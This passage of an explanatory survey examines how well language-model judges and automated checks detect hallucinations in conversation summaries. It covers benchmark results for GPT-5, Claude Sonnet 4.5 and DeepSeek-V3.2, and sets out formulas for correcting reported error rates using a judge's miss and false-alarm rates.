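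The most successful method in the table targets such errors directly by giving ChatGPT a separate prompt for each error type, including a definition of circumstantial inference. ChatGPT lists suspicious passages, then rates from 1 to 5 how well the original dialogue supports each one. Any rating below 5 counts as an error. The researchers report a clear improvement on circumstantial inferences in particular. However, they derived the error types from the same summaries they used to test the method, so it may work less well on new ones.

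It also locates errors poorly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged text that is wrong with the share of wrong text that is flagged, was 33% on the newer summaries. The two human fact-checkers scored 67% when compared with each other.

The results for the specialised checks look doubtful. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a check that scores 39.8% would do better if its answers were reversed. The paper states that summaries scoring above the threshold counted as inconsistent, but a high score on these checks normally means that a summary is consistent. This may be a mistake in the description, but if the researchers did count the summaries this way, QAFactEval's true accuracy on the newer summaries would be about 60%, the same as ChatGPT's with the simple question.

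*FaithBench* reports even lower accuracy, with the best detectors right only about half the time on expert-labelled summaries by ten language models. But the benchmark contains only summaries on which popular detectors, including GPT-4o, had disagreed. When two yes-or-no detectors disagree, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on those summaries must be 50%. The result shows that hard cases exist but does not measure how often detectors fail on ordinary summaries.

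### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Ramnath and colleagues tested newer language models as judges on the strictly annotated conversations in *DIAL-SUMMER*. Given detailed definitions of the error types, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at deciding whether a summary contained a hallucination error, with a balanced accuracy of 68.4%, followed by GPT-5 with 67.2%. The detailed definitions helped these two models only slightly, as they scored 65.4% and 66.1% with a simple definition of hallucination. Llama 3.1 70B did better with the simple definition.

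The researchers also asked the judges to look for one type of error at a time:

| Error type | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed turn | 82.9% | 60.3% |
| Wrong turn sequence | 78.4% | 73.4% |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0% | 56.8% |
| Extrinsic context | 72.9% | 73.2% |
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Wrong linking | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| Extrinsic conversation | 62.8% | 64.7% |
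| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% |

Even when a judge was instructed to look for summaries that mixed up speakers, it was right only about 70% of the time. Each conversation had only two speakers, which should make the task easier than in a group chat.

The low scores for changed meaning are less worrying, because the models may have applied a different standard from the annotators, and a clearer definition might correct this. The annotators' strict definition covers changes that many readers would accept, and Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models are more tolerant.

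Zhou and colleagues obtained much better results with single facts. Three graduate students labelled each of 2,625 facts from 120 conversation summaries, and the majority decided. Seven models then judged the same facts:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.871 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.853 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.805 |
| GPT-4o | 0.774 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.762 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.755 |
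| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.749 |

DeepSeek's 87% here cannot be compared directly with GPT-5's 67% in *DIAL-SUMMER*. DeepSeek checked one short claim at a time, while a verdict on a whole summary depends on every sentence in it. The two studies also used different standards for what counted as an error. The seven models here can be compared fairly with each other, and GPT-4o, which many earlier studies used as a judge, scored ten points below the best.

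### How a judge's mistakes distort a low error rate

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to faulty and correct statements, but in a good summariser's output nearly all statements are correct. A small rate of false alarms can then matter more than a large rate of missed errors. If $p$ is the true share of faulty sentences, $m$ the share of these that the judge misses, and $f$ the share of correct sentences that it wrongly flags, the reported error rate is

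$$r = p(1 - m) + (1 - p)f$$

On the main topics of interviews in *TOFUEVAL*, AlignScore missed 37.9% of the faulty sentences and flagged 23.9% of the correct ones. GPT-4 missed 68.8% and flagged only 1.4%. If these rates stayed the same for better and worse summarisers, the two checks would report the following:

| True error rate | Reported by AlignScore | Reported by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24.7% | 2.0% |
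| 4% | 25.4% | 2.6% |
| 8% | 27.0% | 3.8% |
| 16% | 30.0% | 6.2% |

AlignScore has the higher balanced accuracy of the two, but its estimate of a good summariser's error rate would be useless. At a true rate of 4%, about nine in ten of the errors it flagged would be false alarms. GPT-4's estimate would be correct at a true rate of 2%, but only because its misses and false alarms would cancel out. At a true rate of 16%, its estimate would be less than half the true rate.

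If both error rates of the judge are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{r - f}{1 - m - f}$$

Balanced accuracy is not enough for this correction, because it fixes only the sum of $m$ and $f$. DeepSeek-V3.2, for which the sum is 0.258, rejected 3.6% of GPT-5's facts in OmniCSEval. If it never rejects a supported fact, GPT-5's true error rate is 0.036 / 0.742, or 4.9%. If it wrongly rejects 2% of supported facts, the true rate is 2.2%, and if it wrongly rejects 3.6%, the true rate is zero.

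Differences between summarisers are more reliable than the error rates themselves. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both summarisers, subtracting one reported error rate from the other removes the constant term $f$, and the true difference is the reported one divided by $1 - m - f$. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 9.0% of the facts from GLM-Z1-9B, the weakest of the 28 models. This is 5.4 points more than for GPT-5, and corresponds to a true difference of about 7.3 points. Zhou and colleagues also repeated part of the scoring with GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2 as judges, and the faithfulness rankings remained similar. This agreement supports the ranking but not the error rates, since all three judges could miss the same errors.

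Reporting $m$ and $f$ separately would narrow the uncertainty considerably. If about 5% of the 2,625 labelled facts were unsupported, roughly 2,500 were supported, enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2% to within about half a percentage point. The miss rate would be estimated from only about 130 facts, so it would be uncertain by around seven percentage points, but this matters much less for a summariser that makes few errors.
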